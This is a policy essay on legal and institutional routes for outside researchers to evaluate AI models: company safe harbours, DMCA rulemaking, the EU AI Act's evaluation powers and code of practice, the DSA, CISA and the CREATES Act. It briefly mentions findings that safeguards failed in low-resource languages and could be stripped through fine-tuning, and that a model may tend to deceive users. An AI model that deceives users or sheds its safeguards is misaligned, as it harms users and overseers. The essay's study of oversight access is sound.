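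Meta and Anthropic kept more control over whom they protected. In early 2024, both companies stated in their policies that they "reserve final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". This made the promise less reliable for researchers with damaging results than for those with flattering ones, because the company they were about to embarrass would judge their good faith. Meta's policy also covered only security research.

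Researchers had the best protection that year with Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and test on their own computers without an account that Meta could close. Meta could still end their licence, and under its terms would do so if someone used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

In February 2025, a year after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that many of the developers' policies discouraged it. Companies can change these policies at any time, so researchers should check the current wording before relying on it.

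The same month, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour whose scope depends heavily on how its terms are defined. It protects people who access a computer solely for good-faith testing or investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability". The wording closely follows the Justice Department's policy, but the department asks researchers to avoid harming individuals or the public, while IBM asks them to avoid harming "individuals, the public, and IBM". IBM probably meant damage to its systems, but a nervous researcher might wonder whether bad publicity also counts as harm.

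Individually negotiated contracts protect the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI invited in late 2026, but not a student with an ordinary account.

### HackerOne's standard promise

Companies could avoid each having a different definition by adopting a standard text. HackerOne (2026), whose platform connects companies with people who find flaws in their software, published one for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January. HackerOne says the text gives researchers clear authorization and legal protection. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, it builds on HackerOne's 2022 standard for ordinary software, which many companies have adopted.

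The AI version is broader than IBM's policy. After speaking to Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, CyberScoop reported that it also covers fields such as AI safety, where researchers study unintended behaviour that can affect security. The student's nerve-agent questions would fit that description fairly well. Someone studying whether a model favours male job applicants would have a weaker case if the behaviour must be connected to security.

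A safe harbour statement protects researchers only once a company adopts it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* describes such a statement as a binding commitment that researchers will not face legal risk merely for helping to improve a company's security. Computer-misuse law punishes unauthorized access, so a company that has authorized the research in advance would find it hard to argue in court that the researcher had no permission.

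A company that promises not to sue a researcher gives up only its own claims. A customer whose private data she exposed, or a cloud provider whose computers she disrupted, could still sue her, and a prosecutor could still charge her. The promise is primarily a legal safe harbour, so a researcher who also wants protection against account suspension would need a separate promise.

Good faith is harder to judge in AI safety than in ordinary security work. HackerOne's general standard, explained in *Safe Harbor*, excludes extortion and directs researchers to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed. Disputes over good faith are to be settled by common practice among security researchers. This only works if a common practice exists, and Longpre and colleagues found that people who test AI models disagreed about basic norms, including whether to warn the company before publishing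 and whether to release the prompts that worked.

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has adopted HackerOne's AI text. The success of the 2022 standard is weak evidence of what they will do, because a company can usually fix a security flaw that a researcher finds in ordinary software, but a developer may be unable to fix a model's tendency to deceive users. The finding may also become public while the model is still on sale.

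### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Researchers also tried to get protection that didn't depend on companies' consent. Every three years, the U.S. Copyright Office considers which activities to exempt from the ban on breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress then issues the exemptions. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass the access controls on generative AI systems to study bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that he also wanted it to cover sharing the findings and methods.

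HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the proposed exemption, and Longpre spoke for the academics at a hearing in April 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). One opponent at the hearing was AACS LA, which licenses technology that protects films on disc from copying. Its business has little to do with chatbots, but an exemption for one kind of digital lock can be used to argue for exempting others.

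The Librarian refused the exemption that October for two main reasons. The first, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, was that supporters had not shown that the ban on breaking digital locks significantly deterred researchers from testing AI models.

The second reason was that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem. Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the Copyright Office, concluded that the harms they described came from "third-party control of online platforms", as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Tim Boucher, a trust-and-safety researcher who supported the exemption, had written that a service banned him for testing AI for problems such as bias and harmful content. The service could still have banned him with an exemption in force, because an exemption removes only one kind of legal claim.

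The Copyright Office was careful not to criticize the research itself. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). NTIA, the telecommunications agency, would have supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research. Wilson told reporters that NTIA tends to consider policy more broadly, whereas her office has to consider what the statute allows.

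The refusal came with a clarification that is useful to researchers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office, at the Hacking Policy Council's suggestion, said common AI research techniques do not by themselves break the ban. This makes sense for the student, who types her questions into the same box as every other customer and does not bypass an access control by wording them cleverly. A researcher who broke encryption to copy the model's weights would be in a very different position.

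The clarification covers every developer's models, including those of companies that would never adopt a safe harbour. It is weaker than an exemption, though, because a court could read the statute differently. It also doesn't affect claims under computer-misuse law or the terms of service.

### Does the current review include AI research?

In April 2026, the software platform GitHub was asking developers which issues to raise in the Copyright Office's next DMCA review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The review began in June. In October, the Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely. It grouped the remaining requests, including the contested medical one, into ten classes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's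 *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

The ten exemptions may not include any for AI research. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, a newsletter for investors, names six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two on video games and one on repair. None of these six would help someone test a chatbot, but he does not name the other four.

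The renewals are of some use to AI researchers. One, which the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin requested in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, covers good-faith security research. Another allows academics at nonprofit institutions to break digital locks to analyse large collections of works. According to Gayed, the Office stated in October that this includes compiling data to train AI models. A university could use this exemption to build its own model, but not to examine one that a developer keeps on its own computers.

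The first round of comments on the ten classes closes on 7 December, and any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. If nobody asked for an exemption for AI research this time, that might be because the 2024 clarification had removed most of the need.

### Do companies with safe harbours behave differently?

If safe harbours change developers' behaviour, companies that adopt them should receive more reports of flaws, suspend fewer researchers or give outsiders more access. No published figures appear to compare any of these outcomes before and after a company adopted a safe harbour.

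HackerOne said that its AI text would help companies find and fix risks faster. It said this on the day it published the text, before any company could have had results, and it sells services to the companies it wants to persuade. The claim is still plausible. Researchers had already found that some models' safeguards worked poorly in languages with little training data, and that customers could use a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove safeguards undetected. A promise not to sue might lead people to report similar findings that they currently keep quiet.

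More reports would not necessarily mean more access. A company might receive twice as many reports about its public product and still refuse to let anyone examine an unreleased model. The number of suspensions is also hard to interpret, because developers suspend criminals as well as researchers. The two can look alike to the company, since both may ask hundreds of questions about nerve agents. A drop in suspensions might mean that the company had learned to recognise researchers or had become worse at catching criminals.

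OpenAI's revised policy is the best evidence that outside pressure can lead a developer to change its policy. The company widened its safe harbour in response to a proposal, before the proposal was published. But this doesn't show that the wider safe harbour changed how OpenAI treated researchers, and Longpre and colleagues still described the protected activities as unclear.

Even if companies with safe harbours turned out to be more open, the safe harbours might not be the reason. Companies that already value outside testing have less to lose by adopting one than companies that dislike scrutiny. Similarly, companies with a public policy on reporting flaws seemed more willing to agree in the 2017 experiment, but they may have written the policy because they were already willing.

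Simply comparing developers' safe harbours with the access they later gave could also be misleading. OpenAI had one of the widest safe harbours in 2024 and invited METR and Redwood Research inside two years later, but the attack on Hugging Face explains that invitation much better than a promise not to sue academics does. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October 2026, although in 2024 it had kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

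Safe harbours don't reduce a developer's fear of a duty to deal, and a technical safe harbour could increase it. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to limit research "on the basis that it may be against the interests of our company", and to reinstate researchers they had penalized unfairly. American competition law would hardly ever require either. A developer that made these promises would replace a remote legal risk with a definite obligation, and a rival laboratory that tested models for safety might try to rely on it too. The developer could exclude competitors or promise only reasonable efforts, but its lawyers would probably still find it easier to accept a legal safe harbour, which would mean giving up lawsuits it never planned to bring.

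Developers' reluctance to bind themselves might therefore explain why the safe harbours of 2024 dealt mostly with lawsuits and left researchers' accounts unprotected. A simpler explanation is that developers close accounts to stop misuse and do not want to argue about each closure. A company worried only about misuse should be willing to let a university vouch for researchers in advance, since that would help it tell them apart from criminals. If it refused even when the university's checks were good and put no burden on it, reluctance to be bound would become a more likely explanation.

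## Do clear duties or legal protections lead companies to share more?

Governments can try to increase sharing by giving companies a duty to provide access to specified parties, or by protecting companies from lawsuits for sharing. If AI developers hold back because the law is unclear, protection alone should lead them to give more access. In other fields, though, legal protection has not kept companies sharing, and companies with a clear duty have sometimes done as little as they could.

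For AI, the European Union has relied mainly on duties. Its power to demand access to a model became enforceable only in August 2026, and the European Commission does not appear to have used it by early December.

### The EU's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, for two reasons (European Commission, *Article 92*). The office may check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the documents it has obtained are not enough to tell. It may also investigate "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. The Commission can then demand access to the model, giving its reasons and a deadline.

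A safety researcher can't invoke Article 92 herself. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, but it chooses the model and the experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, its source code and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may also request everything the developer's own employees can see, and may order the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did. Each request must specify the technical means and conditions, so a developer doesn't know exactly what it must provide until it receives one.

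The rules on independence could count against some of the most experienced evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in 2026. These wouldn't automatically disqualify them, but the Commission might prefer someone with fewer ties to the industry, even if they have less practice at testing its newest models.

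The European Commission says it will normally begin with informal talks, its "first tool of choice" according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If the talks fail, it can send formal questions, evaluate the model itself or order the developer to withdraw it. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

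The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that they also received guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

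OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had volunteered documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate their models under Article 92. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

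The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office will therefore have to leave most testing to the developers and the evaluators they choose.

Access would not settle every question. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and that they do not have to disclose these choices. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators can compare them.

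### What the code of practice promises evaluators

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives outside evaluators a larger role. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and "more legal certainty" than developers who prove compliance by other means. The Commission is therefore relying on companies to accept extra commitments in return for clearer law.

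Most large developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets different rules for testing before and after release. Before release, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model unless the model is no riskier than one it has already found safe, or it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must take the missing evaluation into account when it judges the model's risks.

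After release, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one:

- the most capable version on the market;
- the model's written reasoning;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

It must also publish the criteria by which it selects these evaluators.

Under the code, companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing what they find. This covers both safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, one against lawsuits and one against account closures. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business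 days.

The promise protects only the evaluators a company has selected. A doctoral student who tests a chatbot through her own account is not protected unless she applies and the company accepts her. If the company broke the promise, she could complain to the AI Office, but she probably could not sue.

The code doesn't protect developers from competition law either. A signatory that publishes its criteria and accepts some applicants makes it easier for rejected applicants to argue that it treated them unfairly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed anyway. They may have relied on the word "adequate" to limit the commitment, but a company that strongly feared setting precedents would probably not have agreed to take applications.

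### Did European rules change access?

The time evaluators got with new models barely changed in the code's first year. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about two months after the code appeared. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate it, while the code suggests 20 business days. Anthropic may have considered the model exempt because it was no riskier than an earlier one.

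The Future of Life Institute's questionnaires also show little change. OpenAI's answers about its deepest and longest access stayed the same from 2025 to 2026. Meta reported giving deeper access than Google, even though Google had signed the code and Meta had not. Signing the code does not seem to go with greater openness, but three companies are too few to prove much.

Those answers came before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators much deeper access that autumn. The attack on Hugging Face and the White House accord are more likely causes than the Commission's August questions, though those questions covered outside evaluation and may have encouraged the change.

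Negotiations over access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are a closer test. In May 2026, the EU still depended on companies to volunteer access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos but could not say whether it would get access.

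Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, but the two sides argued for months about its type and scope, and American restrictions on foreign access caused further delay. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model launched on 3 September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

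ENISA got access to Mythos 5 within six weeks of the Commission's powers taking effect, so the threat of compulsion may have helped. But Anthropic had agreed in principle before the powers applied, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company and did not mention a formal demand. Clubic therefore seems wrong to call this one of the first practical uses of the AI Act. OpenAI was under the same European law throughout and moved much faster, so the law can't explain most of the difference between the two companies.

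The Commission wanted less of this case-by-case bargaining, and in July it announced plans for common criteria on access for European institutions, companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas*. It accepted that security could justify restrictions but complained that developers rarely explained how they chose who got access.

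### Researchers and social media data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to apply for access themselves, which the AI Act does not. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers research into systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children's health.

Before the Act, each company decided what access to offer and could withdraw it. Twitter, now X, let academics download large numbers of posts for free but ended this in spring 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

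Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Qualified researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can see. The first large platforms have had to provide this data since August 2023. For data the platform keeps to itself, researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then orders the platform to provide the data. A platform can object that this would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it must then propose another way to provide the data or a suitable alternative, and the regulator decides.

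Platforms expanded researchers' access around the time the duty began. TikTok extended its research tool to European academics in July 2023, and Meta launched its Content Library that November. The duty is a likely reason, though TikTok had already opened its tool to American academics, who had no such right of access.

Researchers complained that the new channels were slow and incomplete, and the Commission largely agreed. In October 2025, it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. X resisted more openly, with terms that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. In December 2025, more than two years after the duty took effect, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers.

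Going to court was no faster. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International data on the German election campaign. X contested the order, and Germans voted before the dispute was over.

The route to non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. There appears to be no consolidated public count of applications and refusals, so it is too early to tell whether vetting by a regulator works better than applying to the platform.

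Sharing puts fewer trade secrets at risk for platforms than for AI developers. A researcher who studies posts on X learns little about how to build a competing network, while an evaluator who reads a model's internal states could learn how to build a better model. Developers would therefore object on trade-secret grounds far more often, and with better reason. However, platforms have to protect many more people's private data, a problem that AI evaluators can mostly avoid by writing their own test questions.

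### Threat warnings without fear of lawsuits

The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 took the opposite approach, protecting companies that shared information without requiring them to share it. Companies that spotted an attack had often hesitated to warn others because their lawyers worried about privacy claims, antitrust suits, and the possibility that anything they told the government might become public. The antitrust agencies had issued a reassuring statement in 2014, but it could not stop private lawsuits.

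The Act allows but doesn't require companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a computer that sends malicious software, and ways of defending against attacks. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. A company that follows the rules is immune from lawsuits over the sharing. Companies can also exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law, but the Act doesn't permit price fixing or similar conduct.

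The government also set up an automated exchange for these warnings. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participation had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of warnings shared by over 90%. The immunity was in force throughout. The inspector general attributed the fall largely to one important federal contributor leaving because of security concerns.

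This is good evidence that removing legal risk isn't enough to keep participants sharing information when they have other worries. The immunity may still have helped, because companies might have shared even less without it. They also exchange warnings privately through industry groups, and nobody has a full count of those exchanges.

The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025, which could have provided a better test. Congress restored it on 12 November and, early in 2026, extended it to 30 September of that year. Industry groups had warned that sharing would fall sharply without the Act, but there seems to be no public count that shows whether it did. Any fall would have been hard to attribute to the lapse, because a government shutdown began at the same time and sent home many federal cybersecurity staff. The gap was also short, so companies could have kept sharing because they expected Congress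 to restore their protection.

Legal immunity is most likely to encourage companies to share information like threat indicators, which mostly describe the attacker and cost little to pass on. The AI equivalent would be warnings about misuse or about prompts that defeat safeguards. Giving an outside researcher weeks of access to an unreleased model is much more expensive, and a developer would still have to pay for it even with complete immunity.

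### Drug samples for generic competitors

American drug makers once had a legal problem very similar to the one this theory attributes to AI developers. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine has to test it against the original, which usually takes thousands of doses of the original. Some makers of original drugs refused to sell those doses. By 2018, the Food and Drug Administration had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that had trouble getting samples.

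Several of the drugs were dangerous, and their makers gave safety as a reason for refusing to supply them. Celgene's thalidomide causes severe birth defects, so the company could supply it only under strict controls. The generic drug company Mylan sued Celgene under antitrust law in 2014. Mylan faced the usual difficulties of a refusal-to-deal case, and the two companies settled for $62 million in 2019.

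The CREATES Act, which became law that December, replaced this uncertainty with a specific duty. The maker of an original drug must sell a generic company enough samples for testing, on commercially reasonable terms and normally within 31 days of a request. If it doesn't, the generic company can sue without proving a monopoly. The court can order the maker to deliver the samples, pay the generic company's legal costs, and pay a penalty of up to what it earned from the drug during the delay.

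The Act also deals with the safety objection. For drugs under the strictest controls, the FDA decides whether the generic company's precautions are good enough, and the seller can't override that decision. The seller is not liable if the generic company mishandles the samples during testing.

Few disputes under the Act appear to have gone far in court. This could be because brand-name makers now hand over samples, since refusing is too expensive, or because generic companies ask for fewer samples or settle quietly. The arrival of generics is also a poor measure of the Act's effect, because patents often matter more to when generics reach the market. Generic versions of Revlimid, another Celgene drug that featured in Mylan's lawsuit, reached American patients in 2022 under patent settlements.

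The drug case resembles AI in that a company controls the only thing a tester can use and can cite real dangers for withholding it. But a generic drug maker needs a known quantity of pills and stands to make a lot of money from them, so it has a strong reason to sue. A nonprofit evaluator has little money for a lawsuit and would hesitate to sue a company whose future cooperation it needs. A drug sample also reveals less than access to a model's internal workings would, because patents usually disclose the drug's active ingredient.

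### Clarity, compulsion, penalties or immunity?

Each law combines several features, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

| Rule | Who can insist on access | What protects the company that shares | Penalty for refusing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Its appointed experts must keep secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No known demand by early December 2026 |
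| EU code of practice | Nobody directly, but the AI Office supervises signatories | An easier way to prove compliance | None for declining to sign | Little change in reported access by July 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers, through a regulator for non-public data | The regulator considers trade secrets | Up to 6% of turnover | New but limited channels, and a fine for X |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Nobody | Immunity, including under antitrust law | None | Use of the government's exchange fell |
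| CREATES Act | A generic competitor, in court | No liability for the buyer's mishandling | Up to the drug's revenue during the delay | Few court disputes, no clear measure of the effect |

Legal immunity has the weakest record of getting companies to share more. The cybersecurity exchange shrank even while the law protected its users, because they had reasons besides legal risk to withhold information. The same is probably true of AI developers, who talk mostly about trade secrets. A statute providing that giving one researcher access does not entitle others to it would remove the fear of a duty to deal, but it would help only where a developer already wanted to grant access.

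Clear duties alone did little to increase sharing either. X almost certainly knew that the EU expected it to give researchers public data, since the Commission told it in July 2024 that it appeared to be breaking the law, but it kept resisting until the Commission fined it. Meta and TikTok did more, but took advantage of the parts of the duty that were still vague, such as how much paperwork they could demand from researchers.

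Legal duties backed by quick penalties seem the most promising way to get companies to share more, but the main example is the CREATES Act, and nobody seems to have measured its effect well. That law lets testers sue directly, and the penalty grows with each week of delay. Only the Commission can act under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, and it has a small staff and prefers talks. The prospect of large fines may still lead developers to cooperate before the Commission issues a formal demand.

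Requiring developers to share could also reduce their fear that giving access will create an antitrust duty to deal with rivals. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that Verizon had shared its network only because a statute required it to. A developer that opens a model on the Commission's orders would also be sharing involuntarily, so a rival could not easily use that access against it in an American court.

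The FDA's role in approving precautions may be the feature most worth copying. If a public body certified that an evaluator could protect secrets, and the developer were not liable for the evaluator's mistakes, the developer would find it harder to refuse access on security grounds. Some danger would remain, because an evaluator can't unlearn what she has seen. The AI Office has begun to consider who should qualify, in a workshop covered by the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

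### Do companies stop at the minimum?

A clear minimum could lead companies that already share more to cut back, if their lawyers treat it as all they need to give. Meta seems to have done this with CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered the Content Library instead. The new tool was limited to academic and nonprofit researchers, roughly the people Article 40 covers, so most news organisations could not use it.

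But Meta had stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022, before the Digital Services Act became law, and journalists had used the tool to report embarrassing stories about Facebook. Meta probably wanted to close it anyway, though the new duty may have made closing it easier by letting the company point to a replacement that European law recognised.

AI developers have not yet treated the 20 business days suggested in the code as a maximum. In July 2026, the longest access any of them reported to the Future of Life Institute was shorter than that. A few months later, OpenAI agreed to give both Apollo Research and Transluce more than 20 business days, apparently because of political pressure and its own need for credible reviewers.

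Developers are more likely to give only the minimum depth of access, because the code is vaguer about depth. Under the code, evaluators should be able to see a model's internal states "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think black-box queries could be enough for a minor update, while a major advance might call for white-box access. A developer that wants to give little access can therefore describe its new model as a minor update. The August guidance may leave developers less room to do this, and the AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has proposed going further, by putting the EU's own safety teams inside the laboratories.
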